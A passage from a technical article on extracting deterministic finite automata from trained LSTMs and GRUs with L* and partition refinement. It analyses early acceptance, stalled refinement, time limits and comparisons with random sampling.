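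An implementation must recompute the hypothesis states associated with the cells for every query, because the hypothesis has changed. The successors g(h, x) depend only on the network, so the implementation could save more time by storing them too.

### Queries about a nearly correct hypothesis

Early exits help least when the hypothesis is almost right, because the exploration must then go through many words before it finds one that exposes an error. In a clear case from 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM of hidden size 100 on words that contain one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to 5, with lowercase letters allowed anywhere. The alphabet had 31 symbols. The network classified all 20,000 training words and all 2,000 test words correctly.

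Weiss and colleagues supplied the word 12345 to start the extraction, and the teacher found the counterexample 512345 after 8.2 seconds. After 9.5 seconds in total, L* proposed the correct automaton for the target language. The teacher did not accept it, but explored and refined the partition for another 85.4 seconds and then returned aca11, which the network accepts although the word contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

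The word aca11 ends in 1, whereas any shortest suffix that separates two states of the target automaton is either empty or ends in 5. If the program followed the published procedure, the exploration must therefore have reached aca11 one symbol at a time, not by adding a nonempty suffix to a shorter word. To do this, it had to expand the network states after the empty word, a, ac, aca and aca1, each in its own cell. The hypothesis is in its start state after the first four of these words, so a partition with one cell per hypothesis state would have dropped the state after a and never reached aca11.

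The quantisation runs on similar LSTMs processed 140 steps per second. At that rate, the query could have taken about 12,000 steps in 85.4 seconds, enough to expand fewer than 400 cells at 31 steps each, one per symbol. Expanding all 1,024 cells would have taken nearly four minutes. These figures are rough because the query also spent time training SVMs and resolving conflicts.

The next 12 counterexamples took between 0.5 and 5.7 seconds each to find. They all consist of a few letters followed by 11, such as blw11 and hu11. The network correctly rejected eight of them, which the hypothesis had accepted. L* had apparently generalised too far from the network's error on aca11, and its new hypotheses made mistakes that were much easier to find. The refined partition probably helped as well, though Weiss and colleagues did not measure this. When the extraction stopped after 400 seconds, the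 teacher had still not accepted the hypothesis, which had 118 states and agreed with the network on the whole training set and on at least 99.9% of random words at every length tested.

Query times rose more gradually on a second network, a two-layer GRU trained to recognise JSON lists without nesting. The alphabet had eight symbols for brackets, commas and types of item. This network also classified all its training and test words correctly. After one supplied word, the teacher found the first counterexample in 3.5 seconds, and L* then proposed an automaton that was correct except that it also accepted lists with a missing last item. The next six counterexamples took 7 to 10 seconds each. One later query took 3.2 seconds, but the last three took 27 to 28 seconds each.

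The teacher found 13 counterexamples for this network, and the network itself misclassified eight of them with respect to the target language. For instance, it accepted a list without a closing bracket. The final hypothesis had 441 states, and again the teacher had not accepted it after 400 seconds.

Queries can also be slow with a smaller alphabet. A complete pass over 1,024 cells takes 8,192 steps with the JSON alphabet, about a quarter as many as for the LSTM that counts, but the later JSON queries took several times as long as most of the LSTM's later ones. The hypotheses for the JSON GRU may have become accurate enough that the exploration had to go further to refute them.

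Limiting the number of refinements would shorten such queries. Wickramasinghe and colleagues stop their extraction after more than ten refinements without a counterexample, because they consider further splitting unproductive. For the LSTM that counts, a similar rule might have ended the 85-second query before the teacher found aca11. The extraction would then have returned the target automaton, and a user would have concluded that the network had learned its task perfectly.

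### Accepting too early

To test how much the method relies on its safeguards, Weiss and colleagues repeated the 2022 extractions on the same 180 networks with an initial split depth of 1 and no random words. The table compares seven of the 18 groups. Each figure is an average over the ten networks in a group, and accuracy is how often the extracted automaton agrees with the network on random words of length 100.

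| Network and hidden size | Symbols / states of target | With both safeguards: counterexamples, states, accuracy | Without: counterexamples, states, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 100 | 3 / 5 | 2.0, 5.0, 1.00 | 0.0, 2.0, 0.66 |
| GRU, 500 | 5 / 5 | 2.1, 4.9, 1.00 | 0.0, 1.8, 0.74 |
| GRU, 500 | 3 / 10 | 3.8, 10.0, 1.00 | 0.3, 2.5, 0.59 |
| LSTM, 100 | 3 / 5 | 2.0, 5.0, 1.00 | 0.1, 2.1, 0.63 |
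| LSTM, 500 | 5 / 5 | 2.3, 5.0, 1.00 | 0.0, 1.8, 0.74 |
| LSTM, 50 | 3 / 10 | 5.2, 67.8, 0.88 | 1.6, 15.8, 0.65 |
| LSTM, 500 | 3 / 10 | 4.0, 10.0, 1.00 | 0.0, 1.7, 0.54 |

Without the safeguards, most runs accepted the first hypothesis of L*. In 17 of the 18 groups, these runs averaged at most 0.3 counterexamples and took less than 0.7 seconds, compared with 3 to 31 seconds for the full method. Accuracy fell to between about 0.55 and 0.75. The remaining group, LSTMs with hidden size 50 and ten-state targets, had learned its languages imperfectly. It averaged 1.6 counterexamples and 9.5 seconds, but its accuracy was still only 0.65.

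The size of the network made almost no difference. For targets with five symbols, accuracy was 0.74 for all three sizes of both LSTM and GRU. The first hypothesis depends only on how the network classifies words of up to two symbols, and networks trained on the same language nearly always agree on those words.

Weiss and colleagues removed both safeguards at once, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effect of the deep first split from that of the random words. The depth cannot matter, though, if the network classifies the empty word and every one-symbol word the same way. The first hypothesis then has a single state. A partition conflict requires two different hypothesis states, so the teacher never makes the first split, whatever the value of d. It explores the empty word and the one-symbol words, finds no disagreement and accepts the hypothesis.

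The averages show how often this happened. Before the first counterexample, the table in L* has only one column, so the hypothesis has at most two states. If ten runs without a counterexample return 1.8 states on average, eight must have returned two states and two must have returned one. By the same reasoning, two of the ten targets with five symbols and three of the ten targets with ten states led to a one-state hypothesis, while none of the smallest targets did. For these five languages, the extraction could have continued only with extra words.

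The Tomita languages show the same effect. With both safeguards, the method extracted all seven correctly, and only for languages 3, 4 and 7 was the first counterexample a random word. Language 3 excludes words in which an odd-length run of 1s is followed later by an odd-length run of 0s. Language 4 excludes words that contain 000. Language 7 consists of words made up of a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty. All three languages contain the empty word, 0 and 1, so the first hypothesis accepts everything.

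No other Tomita language gives a one-state hypothesis. The first hypothesis is correct for language 1, which consists of the words without a 0. For languages 2, 5 and 6, a two-symbol word refutes the first hypothesis. The exploration can find that word if the network states after 0 and after 1 lie in different cells. A split along ten coordinates is much more likely to separate these two states than a split along one.

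The 2018 experiments help to judge the deep split by itself because Weiss and colleagues did not add random words. They used a depth of 10 and checked one accepted and one rejected word at every query. In 54 extractions from networks trained on random automata, the only premature acceptance they noted was the two-state automaton already mentioned. It came from an LSTM of hidden size 100 trained on a five-state automaton with three symbols.

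The three automata in that group agreed with their networks on an average of 93.7% of random words of length 100 and 91.1% of the training set. If the other two automata matched their networks completely, the two-state automaton agreed with its network on about 81% of the random words and 73% of the training words. There were few such failures, which suggests that a deep split and two fixed words are enough for most small random languages. However, Weiss and colleagues trained the 2018 and 2022 networks on different data, so the two sets of results cannot safely be compared directly.

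A coarse partition is risky when one representative stands for a whole cell. Wickramasinghe and colleagues avoid this by running the network on every word they test and looking up the cells of the actual hidden states. As long as no cell mixes accepted and rejected states, even two cells are enough to classify every word as the network does. Their final partitions had only 2 to 17 cells. However, there are many words to test, 65,534 for a two-symbol alphabet and lengths 1 to 15, and 38 of their 54 extractions with flat cuts used the full ten seconds. An error in such a search is more likely to come from the limits on time and word length than from a coarse partition.

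### Choosing the depth and the extra words

Adding one to the depth d doubles the number of cells and, if the exploration reaches them all, the computation needed for every complete pass. With three symbols, a depth of 10 takes little computation. With 28 or 38 symbols, it may be worth starting at 7, the lower end of the range that Weiss and colleagues recommended in 2018, because the largest possible pass is then one-eighth the size it would be at 10.

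The benefit of a greater depth d is less predictable than its drawbacks. Each further cut uses a coordinate with a smaller gap, and the first split compares only states reached after at most one symbol. A higher d may therefore only add cells that the exploration never reaches or that separate equivalent states.

The two fixed words, one accepted and one rejected, add almost no work and should be included in every run. They matter most when accepted words are rare. In the simple email language of Weiss and colleagues, the shortest address has seven characters, and only about one in 61 million random seven-character words over the 38-symbol alphabet is valid. Weiss and colleagues supplied the word 0@m.com for their email network. Without it, the extraction could have ended with an automaton that rejects everything.

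Random words are a good defence against hypotheses that are often wrong. A batch of 100 words with lengths from 0 to 10 takes about 500 network steps, far fewer than a pass over 1,024 cells, and the teacher runs it only when it is about to accept. If the hypothesis is wrong on a fraction q of the words drawn in this way, the probability that N independent words all miss the error is

(1 − q)^N

If an automaton is wrong about a quarter of the words, as in the better groups without safeguards, the chance of finding no error in 100 random words is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. If it is wrong about one word in 100, the chance is 37%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 300 words. Drawing lengths from 0 to 100 increases the number of steps for 100 words to about 5,000 but tests behaviour that short words cannot show.

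Random words are a poor substitute for a fine partition when errors are rare. In the network that counts from 1 to 5, the errors were words made of letters followed by 11. Only about one in 2,100 random words of up to ten symbols has this form, and the network correctly rejects many of them. Even if it had accepted them all, a batch of 100 random words would have found such an error less than 5% of the time.

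The teacher can also derive test words from the structure of the hypothesis automaton. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* does this with model-guided conformance testing, and in its experiments such tests refuted wrong automata that other extraction methods had produced. The teacher can run these tests when it would otherwise accept, without changing the partition.

### Signs of early acceptance

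An extraction that ends with one or two states after no counterexamples may be wrong and is worth testing further. With the safeguards in place, the 2022 runs used an average of 1.8 to 3.0 counterexamples for five-state targets and 3.8 to 5.6 for ten-state targets. However, a very simple language, such as Tomita language 1, can be learned without any.

If the final pass has the same number of cells as the hypothesis has states, as in the worked example, the agreement adds little evidence. In a pass with many more cells than states, the teacher has followed the network along words that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, which is how it found aca11.

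It also helps to record where each counterexample came from. When a random word refutes a hypothesis that the exploration would have accepted, the partition was too coarse to reveal that error. L* will correct the hypothesis, but other errors of the same kind may remain. Repeating the extraction with a greater depth or a different order of symbols is a reasonable check. If two extractions return different automata, any word they classify differently is a counterexample to one of them, and running the network on that word shows which.

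Finally, a user can compare the accepted automaton with the network on new words, including words longer than those used in extraction. Even if agreement is high, the automaton may still lack a state that random words seldom reach. For GRUs of hidden size 500 and five-state targets over five symbols, the automata extracted with both safeguards had 4.9 states on average, so at least one of the ten was smaller than its target. Their average accuracy still rounded to 1.00 at every word length Weiss and colleagues tested.

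## When refinement stalls

An extraction may also run until its time limit without accepting any hypothesis, for one of three reasons. A split can fail to separate the network states in conflict, so the same conflict returns. The splits can keep succeeding without leading to a counterexample or an acceptance. Or the teacher can answer quickly while L* takes longer and longer to build its next hypothesis. Each problem needs a different remedy, so a log should record enough to tell them apart. For every conflict, it should give the cell, the two words and the two hypothesis states. It should also give the number of cells that each pass reaches and the time of every counterexample and new hypothesis.

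### A conflict that keeps returning

The SVM can leave the network state h that caused a conflict on the same side as all of H, the set of states previously mapped to the same cell. If the split separates h from only some members of H, later passes can repair it.

If the split doesn't separate h from any of them, the next pass visits the same states in the same order and meets the same conflict. The SVM trains on the same data and draws the same boundary. This time the new cell is empty, because the first split has already moved every vector beyond that boundary to another leaf. The procedure repeats until it reaches a limit. In the log, the same two words and two hypothesis states appear in every pass. The tree gains one cell each time, but the exploration still reaches the same number of cells.

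The teacher can prevent this by looking up h and the members of H in the new tree before it continues. If they all still share a leaf, it can replace the SVM with the flat cut that Wickramasinghe and colleagues use, placed between h and one member of H. If h and a member of H are identical vectors, the program has a bug. The network classifies every continuation the same way from identical vectors, so a correct program would have found a counterexample.

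### Splits that lead nowhere

When the splits work but the query doesn't end, the log shows new words at every conflict and a growing number of reached cells, while the hypothesis stays the same. This can happen even if the hypothesis is correct. Suppose a network reads words over the single letter a. Its hidden value starts at 0 and grows by 1 with each letter, and the network accepts when the value is even. Two states are enough for this language, and L*'s first hypothesis is correct.

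The first refinement cuts between 0 and 1. In the next pass, 1 and 2 both fall into the upper cell but correspond to different hypothesis states. The network and the hypothesis classify both words the same way, so the teacher cuts again, between 1 and 2. Then 3 falls into the same cell as 2, and so on. The teacher has concrete words to justify every split, but in exact arithmetic the query never ends. In an acceptor with a linear classifier, accepted and rejected states can't mix along a line like this, but states that only a longer suffix separates can.

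This pattern may show up in the log as the same suffix repeatedly separating the same two hypothesis states. One remedy would be to split the cell by behaviour instead of position. The teacher would run the network on the separating suffix from each vector and assign the vector to a cell according to whether the network accepts. In the example, a single split with the empty suffix puts all even values in one cell and all odd values in the other. If every split worked this way, two network states in different cells would always be inequivalent, so there could be at most n − 1 splits for a network whose language requires n states.

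Weiss and colleagues did not try such splits, which would lose some of the accidental separations that help the exploration find errors in the hypothesis. A long series of splits can also eventually succeed, as it did in the 85-second query that found aca11.

### A limit on the number of splits

If the network can reach only N different states, and every split separates at least two of them that shared a cell, the extraction can make at most N − 1 splits.

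The proof uses the number of cells that contain at least one reachable state. This number is 1 before the first split. Each split puts two reachable states from the same cell into different cells and merges no cells, so the number rises by at least one. It can't exceed N, because the cells don't overlap and each counted cell contains a reachable state. There can therefore be at most N − 1 splits.

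The teacher keeps its partition between queries, so this limit applies to the whole extraction. The limit also guarantees that the extraction ends. Once no more splits are possible, each query ends with a counterexample or an acceptance, and each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, which never has more than N states.

For real-valued states, N may be infinite, as in the network that adds 1 at every letter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, that network's state stops growing at 2^24, because adding 1 no longer changes it. The network can therefore reach 2^24 + 1 states, and with cuts halfway between neighbouring values, the extraction makes 2^24 splits, about 16.8 million. At 600 network steps per second, the steps alone would take almost eight hours, even without restarts. The tree would be a chain, so the lookups would need about 140 trillion tests. This network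 has only one hidden value, and the limit can be far higher for a vector of 100.

The limit would be useful for a network whose states form a few tight clusters. If no cut passes through a cluster, the same proof works with clusters in place of states. Van Rossem and Saxe counted nearby states as one, so the clusters they observed may have contained many distinct vectors. Weiss and colleagues mention a network design by Wang and Niepert (2019) whose training pushes it to move between a finite number of learned states. For an ordinary LSTM or GRU, a user knows neither N nor the number of clusters in advance, so they cannot use the formula to set a time limit.

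### Fast queries and slow updates

L* was the bottleneck in the stalled extractions that Weiss and colleagues studied most closely. For their 2022 paper, they generated ten random minimal DFAs, each with ten states and a ten-letter alphabet. For each DFA, they trained a two-layer LSTM and a two-layer GRU at hidden sizes 50 and 100, making 40 networks in total. The training routine that had worked for smaller targets left these networks with an average test accuracy below 80%. The paper's text gives this figure as "0.8%", but its table lists averages of 0.74 to 0.79 and its conclusion gives less than 80%, so the percent sign must be a mistake.

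They extracted an automaton from each network five times, starting afresh each time, with time limits of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 seconds. The next table compares the shortest and longest limits. Each row gives averages over ten networks, and accuracy is the share of random words of length 10 on which the automaton and the network agree.

| Network and hidden size | Time limit | Last hypothesis: counterexamples, states, accuracy | Abstract automaton: states after minimisation, accuracy |
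|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 50 s | 5.9, 116, 0.84 | 157, 0.66 |
| LSTM, 50 | 1,000 s | 9.1, 810, 0.89 | 162, 0.65 |
| LSTM, 100 | 50 s | 5.0, 113, 0.77 | 304, 0.62 |
| LSTM, 100 | 1,000 s | 7.6, 728, 0.81 | 309, 0.61 |
| GRU, 50 | 50 s | 6.3, 132, 0.86 | 349, 0.68 |
| GRU, 50 | 1,000 s | 9.7, 830, 0.89 | 353, 0.68 |
| GRU, 100 | 50 s | 5.0, 141, 0.76 | 508, 0.61 |
| GRU, 100 | 1,000 s | 7.5, 780, 0.81 | 517, 0.61 |

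Given twenty times as long to run, the extractions used about three more counterexamples and produced hypotheses five to seven times as large, but accuracy rose by only three to five points.

The partitions averaged 1,029 to 1,035 cells, barely more than the 1,024 produced by a full first split. Recurring conflicts or endless splitting would have kept adding cells, but the ten runs in each group added no more than about 110 in total. Neither problem can explain why all these runs timed out.

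The queries were also fast, averaging less than 1.5 seconds, so ten would take less than 15 of the 1,000 seconds. But every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds on a single update of the hypothesis. With the shorter limits, the longest updates took more than 10, 48, 60 and 170 seconds. This problem appears in a log as a stable number of cells and a growing delay between each counterexample and the next hypothesis.

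The size of the L* table explains the gap. For a hypothesis with n states over m letters, the table needs at least 1 + nm rows, one for the empty word and one for each one-letter extension of a prefix. The n prefixes must have different rows, and c columns allow only 2^c different rows, so the table also needs at least log₂ n columns. With 830 states and ten letters, the table has at least 8,301 rows and 10 columns, or 83,010 entries. If the words average five letters, filling it takes about 415,000 network steps. A complete pass over 1,034 cells takes only 10,340 steps.

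Slow updates can also affect a network with perfect test results. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on email addresses classified all its training and test words correctly. In a 400-second extraction, the teacher found seven counterexamples in a total of 26 seconds. One of them was 25.net, which the network accepts although it has no @ sign. L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after 178 seconds, and the teacher refuted it 4.4 seconds later. L* spent the remaining 217 seconds on an update it never finished. The email alphabet has 38 symbols, so every new state added 38 rows to the table.

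If L* is still learning when the time runs out, a longer limit may help. One of the LSTMs that Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested had learned to accept words whose fifth letter from the end is 1. The last refinement or counterexample came 9.98 seconds into the 10 allowed. The hypothesis then had 28 states and agreed with the network on 68% of the words, because the language needs 32 states, one for each pattern of the last five letters. By contrast, in 13 of the 18 LSTM runs that used all 10 seconds, the last refinement or counterexample came in the first five.

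### What to return at the time limit

At the time limit, Weiss and colleagues return the last hypothesis that L* completed. If L* was in the middle of an update, the teacher has already refuted this hypothesis, so it is wrong about at least one word. They could return the current abstract automaton instead, but it was less accurate than the hypothesis for every type of network and every time limit. For the GRUs of hidden size 50, the abstract automaton's average accuracy after 1,000 seconds was 0.68, compared with 0.89 for the hypothesis.

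They suggest two explanations. One is that the teacher looks for a counterexample before it refines the partition, so most conflicts improve the hypothesis. The other is that L* can look further ahead than the exploration does because of the suffixes in its table.

The first explanation fits the small number of splits, but after 50 seconds the abstract automata had more states than the hypotheses in all four groups and were still less accurate. For the GRUs of size 100, they had 508 states and an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 141 states and 0.76 for the hypotheses.

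The second explanation accounts for this better. A hypothesis with 141 states over ten letters agrees with the network on at least 11,288 table entries, though some entries may repeat the same word. The exploration guarantees the abstract automaton's agreement with the network on only one word per cell, roughly a thousand words in total. However, an abstract automaton can be accurate without looking ahead if its cells are fine enough. Halving every coordinate showed this for many networks with five-state targets.

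The position of the cells may also matter. Nearly all the boundaries in these partitions came from the first split, which compares only states that the network reaches after at most one letter. Weiss and colleagues did not test whether the results change when the first cuts are chosen from states reached after longer words, or when the teacher refines the partition first instead of preferring counterexamples.

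Even the better automaton describes some of these networks poorly. The networks of size 100 agree with their ten-state targets on 78% to 79% of the test words. After 50 seconds, the extracted hypotheses agreed with these networks on 77% of the training words, which come from the same distribution as the test words. So the hypotheses described the networks no better than the ten-state targets did, despite having more than 100 states. After 1,000 seconds, the hypotheses' agreement reached 82% to 83%. Extraction worked better for the networks of size 50, where the hypotheses reached 90% agreement and the targets only 74% to 75%.

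The last hypothesis may also be worse than an earlier one. The 134-state email automaton did little better than chance on the training set. A program could keep every hypothesis and return the one that agrees best with the network on a fixed sample of words. It would need to run the network on the sample only once.

### A faster learner

Weiss and colleagues recommend a more efficient version of L*, such as the TTT algorithm that Isberner, Howar and Steffen published in 2014. TTT stores its suffixes in a tree whose leaves are the hypothesis states. To find the state for a new word, it makes membership queries only for the suffixes on one path through the tree, while L* makes them for every suffix in its table.

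The savings depend on how many columns the table has beyond the minimum, which the paper does not report. The 2018 pseudocode adds one suffix per counterexample, so c counterexamples would give c+1 columns and at most 2^(c+1) states. But the GRUs of size 100 averaged 780 states after 7.5 counterexamples, and 8.5 columns would allow only about 360. Individual runs may differ widely from these averages, but the program probably added more suffixes than the pseudocode does, and TTT could avoid some of the resulting queries.

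The possible saving has a limit. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, point out that any learner needs enough information to identify one of exponentially many minimal automata. With n states and m letters there are about

n^(nm) · 2^n / (n − 1)!

different automata. The first factor counts the ways to choose the transitions and the second the ways to choose the accepting states, and the division removes copies that differ only in the names of the states. For 830 states and ten letters, the binary logarithm of this number is about 74,000. A learner therefore needs roughly that many yes-or-no answers to identify a typical automaton of this size, apart from what it learns from counterexamples. The smallest possible L* table has 83,010 entries, so TTT would save little if the real table was close to the minimum.

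A faster learner would also barely improve the accuracy of these 40 extractions. Running them for twenty times as long raised accuracy by three to five points, and a learner twenty times as fast would presumably do about the same. It would help more with a language like the one that needs 32 states, where the hypothesis was still improving. No one seems to have tested a faster learner on stalled networks yet. Wickramasinghe and colleagues changed how the teacher splits cells but kept L* as the learner.

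Fica and Otop reduce the number of queries by giving the learner rewriting rules as advice. Each rule pairs two strings, and replacing the first with the second inside a word never changes the verdict. Before the learner asks the teacher about a word, a program simplifies the word with the rules and checks whether the answer is already known. The program also checks each hypothesis against the rules. If the two strings in a rule lead from some state to two different states, the program can construct two words that must have the same verdict but the hypothesis classifies differently. One membership query then shows which is a counterexample.

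The advice must be true of the language that the teacher answers for, and Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning it. This is a problem when the teacher is a network that makes mistakes. For example, deleting a lowercase letter never changes whether a word belongs to the language that counts from 1 to 5, so a learner given this rule would treat aca11 as 11. If the network accepts aca11 but rejects 11, the learner would miss the kind of error that extraction can reveal. It would be safer to use the rule as a source of tests, by running the network on both words and comparing its outputs.

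### Tolerating irregular networks

Weiss and colleagues also blame L*'s intolerance to noise. The noise here consists of exceptions to a simpler rule, and L* adds states to reproduce each exception it meets. Repeating a query would not remove this noise, because the network always classifies a given word the same way. A tolerant learner would have to ignore some of the network's classifications, which makes sense if the user wants the network's main rule but defeats the purpose if the user is looking for its mistakes.

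One approach is to accept an approximate automaton. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025), a survey of testing methods that learn models, describes Bounded-L*, an algorithm by Mayr and colleagues that approximates a recurrent network with a DFA. An approximate learner can stop before it reproduces every exception, but it may then miss errors such as aca11.

Another approach is to let the teacher leave some words unclassified. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) presents an algorithm that looks for a smallest DFA that classifies the remaining words correctly. One of its examples is an online store that crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. An exact description of the inputs that cause the crash needs 20 states, many of them for unrelated actions such as logging in and out. When the teacher left some words unclassified,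 the algorithm learned an automaton that describes only the bug. It also learned descriptions of bugs in control software for lithography machines.

A teacher built on a network could similarly withhold its verdict on words that the user considers irrelevant. The equivalence query would need to change, however, because resolving a partition conflict requires verdicts on two words that end in the same separating suffix. If the teacher withholds one of them, it may be unable to justify either a counterexample or a refinement. The teacher would also have to decide which words to leave out, and the network makes errors on ordinary words as well as unusual ones.

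Passive learning avoids slow L* updates altogether. The algorithm of Slimi and colleagues needs only a fixed set of recorded runs, but it cannot query a new word when those runs leave a question open. It gave good results on the Tomita languages, but those results don't establish how well it would work on networks as irregular as these 40.

If the user wants an automaton for the intended language, retraining the network may be easier. The first GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on the sixth Tomita language reached only 78% validation accuracy after 100 passes through the data, about the same as the networks whose extractions stalled. They trained it again with a slightly different learning rate schedule until it made no errors on the training and validation sets. The method then extracted the correct automaton in less than a second.

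## Comparison with other ways of finding counterexamples

A teacher can look for counterexamples without grouping hidden states into cells, by drawing random words, building test words from the hypothesis, or searching the network's states directly. The first two methods only need to know whether the network accepts each word, so they work even when nobody can inspect its hidden states. Exploring cells requires more access to the network and more code, so to be worth using, it should find counterexamples that the simpler methods miss or take too long to find.

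### Balanced parentheses

Weiss and colleagues compared refinement with random sampling on the language of balanced parentheses, whose words use the letters a to z and the two parentheses, 28 symbols in all. A word belongs to the language if its parentheses balance, as in `a(a)ba` or `()(())`. No DFA recognises this language, but one with n + 2 states can recognise the balanced words nested at most n deep. It needs one state for each number of unclosed parentheses from 0 to n, and one for words that have an unmatched closing parenthesis or nest deeper than n.

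Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of hidden size 50, on about 44,600 words nested up to 11 deep. Both networks classified every training word correctly. They then ran L* on each network twice, once with refinement and once with a random sampler, and gave each run 400 seconds. The sampler drew up to 1,000 words of length 1, then up to 1,000 of length 2, and so on until the network and the hypothesis disagreed on a word. For fairness, they also gave the sampler the two fixed words that the refinement method checked at every query.

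The table shows how many seconds each counterexample took to find. A dash means that the run did not find one.

| Counterexample | GRU, refinement | GRU, sampling | LSTM, refinement | LSTM, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `))` | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Balanced, 2 deep | 1.2 | 32.6 | 1.6 | 57.5 |
| Balanced, 3 deep | 2.1 | – | 3.1 | 231.5 |
| Balanced, 4 deep | 3.1 | – | 3.1 | – |
| Balanced, 5 deep | 3.8 | – | 3.4 | – |
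| Balanced, 6 deep | 4.4 | – | 4.7 | – |
| Balanced, 7 deep | 6.6 | – | 6.3 | – |
| Balanced, 8 deep | 9.2 | – | 9.2 | – |
| Balanced, 9 deep | – | – | 14.0 | – |

The first hypothesis had two states and treated an opening and a closing parenthesis alike at the start of a word, so it accepted `))`. Each later hypothesis recognised the balanced words up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Refinement reached depth 8 on both networks, while sampling reached depth 2 on the GRU and 3 on the LSTM. K-means, with up to 100 clusters, produced automata that only roughly resembled the language to depth 3.

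Refinement found counterexamples made up only of parentheses, such as `((()))`. The sampler's counterexamples contained many irrelevant letters, as in `(()i)ma` for the GRU, and `tg(gu()uh)` and `((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew` for the LSTM. The automata extracted using refinement agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training words, while those extracted using sampling agreed on 87.12% for the GRU and 94.19% for the LSTM.

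Refinement found two further counterexamples for the GRU, in 10.7 and 8.3 seconds. The first is an unbalanced word that the network wrongly accepts, even though it made no mistakes on its training words. After these two counterexamples, the hypothesis no longer matched balanced parentheses to any depth. The sampler found no error of this kind.

On the LSTM, the refinement queries took only 47 of the 400 seconds, and L* was still processing the word with nesting depth 9 when time ran out. A correct automaton for depth 9 needs only 11 states, so the long update suggests that L* had begun to encounter exceptions in the network's behaviour.

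The gap between the methods is large, but it comes from one run of each method on two networks. The people who developed refinement also chose the sampler.

### Why random words rarely nest

In a uniformly random word over this alphabet, one symbol in 14 is a parenthesis on average. The word `(())` appears on average once in 614,656 random words of length 4. Longer words have room for more parentheses, but these must balance. At length 10, about one word in 4,500 is balanced and nested at least two deep. At length 24, about one in 13,000 is balanced and nested at least three deep.

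A sampler that draws 1,000 words of each length has about a 28% chance of finding a balanced word nested three deep by the time it reaches length 24. The LSTM's sampler found one at that length, which is slightly better than expected.

Starting with short words made counterexamples harder for the sampler to find. At length 100, about one random word in 120 is balanced and nested at least three deep, so a sampler would need about 12,000 network steps to find one. The times in the experiment imply roughly 1,000 steps per second, so this search would take 12 seconds instead of 231.5. This assumes that the network still accepts such words, but Weiss and colleagues tested these networks on random words only up to length 28.

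Sampling longer words doesn't solve the problem at greater depths. Even at the best length, around 700 or 800 symbols, a sampler would need more than a million steps to find a balanced word nested nine deep. That would take about 20 minutes, compared with 14 seconds for refinement.

The teacher could instead draw from the training words, which nest up to 11 deep. These would probably expose the missing depths quickly, so a fair test of refinement should include them. But they could not reveal the GRU's error, because the network classifies all of them correctly. The held-out words were of little help either. Weiss and colleagues drew up to 1,000 uniformly random words at each of ten lengths up to 28, and that set probably contains no balanced word nested three deep.

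### How the exploration reaches deep words

Suppose the hypothesis is correct up to depth 2. After `(((`, it is in a rejecting state that it never leaves. The network keeps counting, so its state after `((()`, which leaves two parentheses open, should be close to its state after `((`. If these two network states share a cell, the exploration finds a partition conflict, because the hypothesis is in different states after the two words.

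The shortest suffix that separates the two hypothesis states is `))`. The teacher therefore tests `(())` and `((()))`. The network accepts both, but the hypothesis rejects `((()))`, so that string becomes the counterexample.

The exploration had to reach only the first four symbols of this word, and the other two came from the hypothesis. Similarly, it needs to reach only the first ten symbols of the 18-symbol word nested nine deep. The counterexamples in the experiment fit this explanation, but exploring each word one symbol at a time could also have found them.

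Hidden states also help the teacher avoid exploring words that differ only in their letters. A letter doesn't change the number of open parentheses, so the network states after `((` and `((a` will often share a cell. When they do, the exploration drops the second word and never tries its continuations, because the hypothesis state is also the same after both words. Expanding each cell takes 28 network steps, whereas the number of possible words grows 28-fold with each added symbol.

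This route can fail if the state after `(((` shares a cell with the state after a word such as `)`, which cannot be extended to an accepted word. The hypothesis is then in the same rejecting state after both, so there is no conflict, and the exploration drops `(((` before it can find the error. The deep first split makes this less likely, and such a failure evidently did not stop either extraction before depth 8.

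### Email addresses

Random sampling did even worse on the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognise simple email addresses. Both methods started with the valid address 0@m.com. Refinement found seven more counterexamples, while the sampler found none in 400 seconds.

All seven counterexamples that refinement found end in .net or something close, such as .nem or .not. Over this alphabet of 38 symbols, only about one random word in 2.1 million ends in .net. Drawing longer words doesn't help, because the last four symbols must still be .net. If this network was as fast as the ones for balanced parentheses, the sampler could have tested about 28,000 words in 400 seconds, with about a 1% chance that any ended in .net.

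The supplied address probably helped refinement more than it helped the sampler. L* uses the address to find new states and separating suffixes, and refinement's exploration then follows those states and builds test words from the suffixes. The sampler draws the same kinds of words regardless of the hypothesis.

### The case for sampling

Sampling works well on simpler languages. Weiss and colleagues used it to extract all seven Tomita languages correctly, in about 10 seconds each, with up to 1,000 words per query and no exploration. Sampling also succeeded on many of their random regular languages. Refinement took less than a second on each Tomita language, but it tested only 100 random words before accepting a hypothesis. Much of the difference in time may therefore come from the larger samples.

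Sampling does not use hidden states, so it works with any network that classifies words. Mayr and Yovine published an L*-based sampling method in 2018 and analysed it in terms of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC guarantee limits the probability that the teacher accepts a hypothesis whose error rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give a formula for the sample size. At the i-th equivalence query, the teacher draws

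n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

independent examples from a fixed distribution. Here ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the largest acceptable probability of a wrong acceptance.

If a hypothesis has an error rate above ε, n examples all miss its errors with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). With n(i) examples, e^(−εn) equals δ/2^i. However many queries L* makes, these bounds add up to at most δ. With ε and δ both at 0.005, the teacher needs about 1,200 examples for the first query and 2,450 for the tenth.

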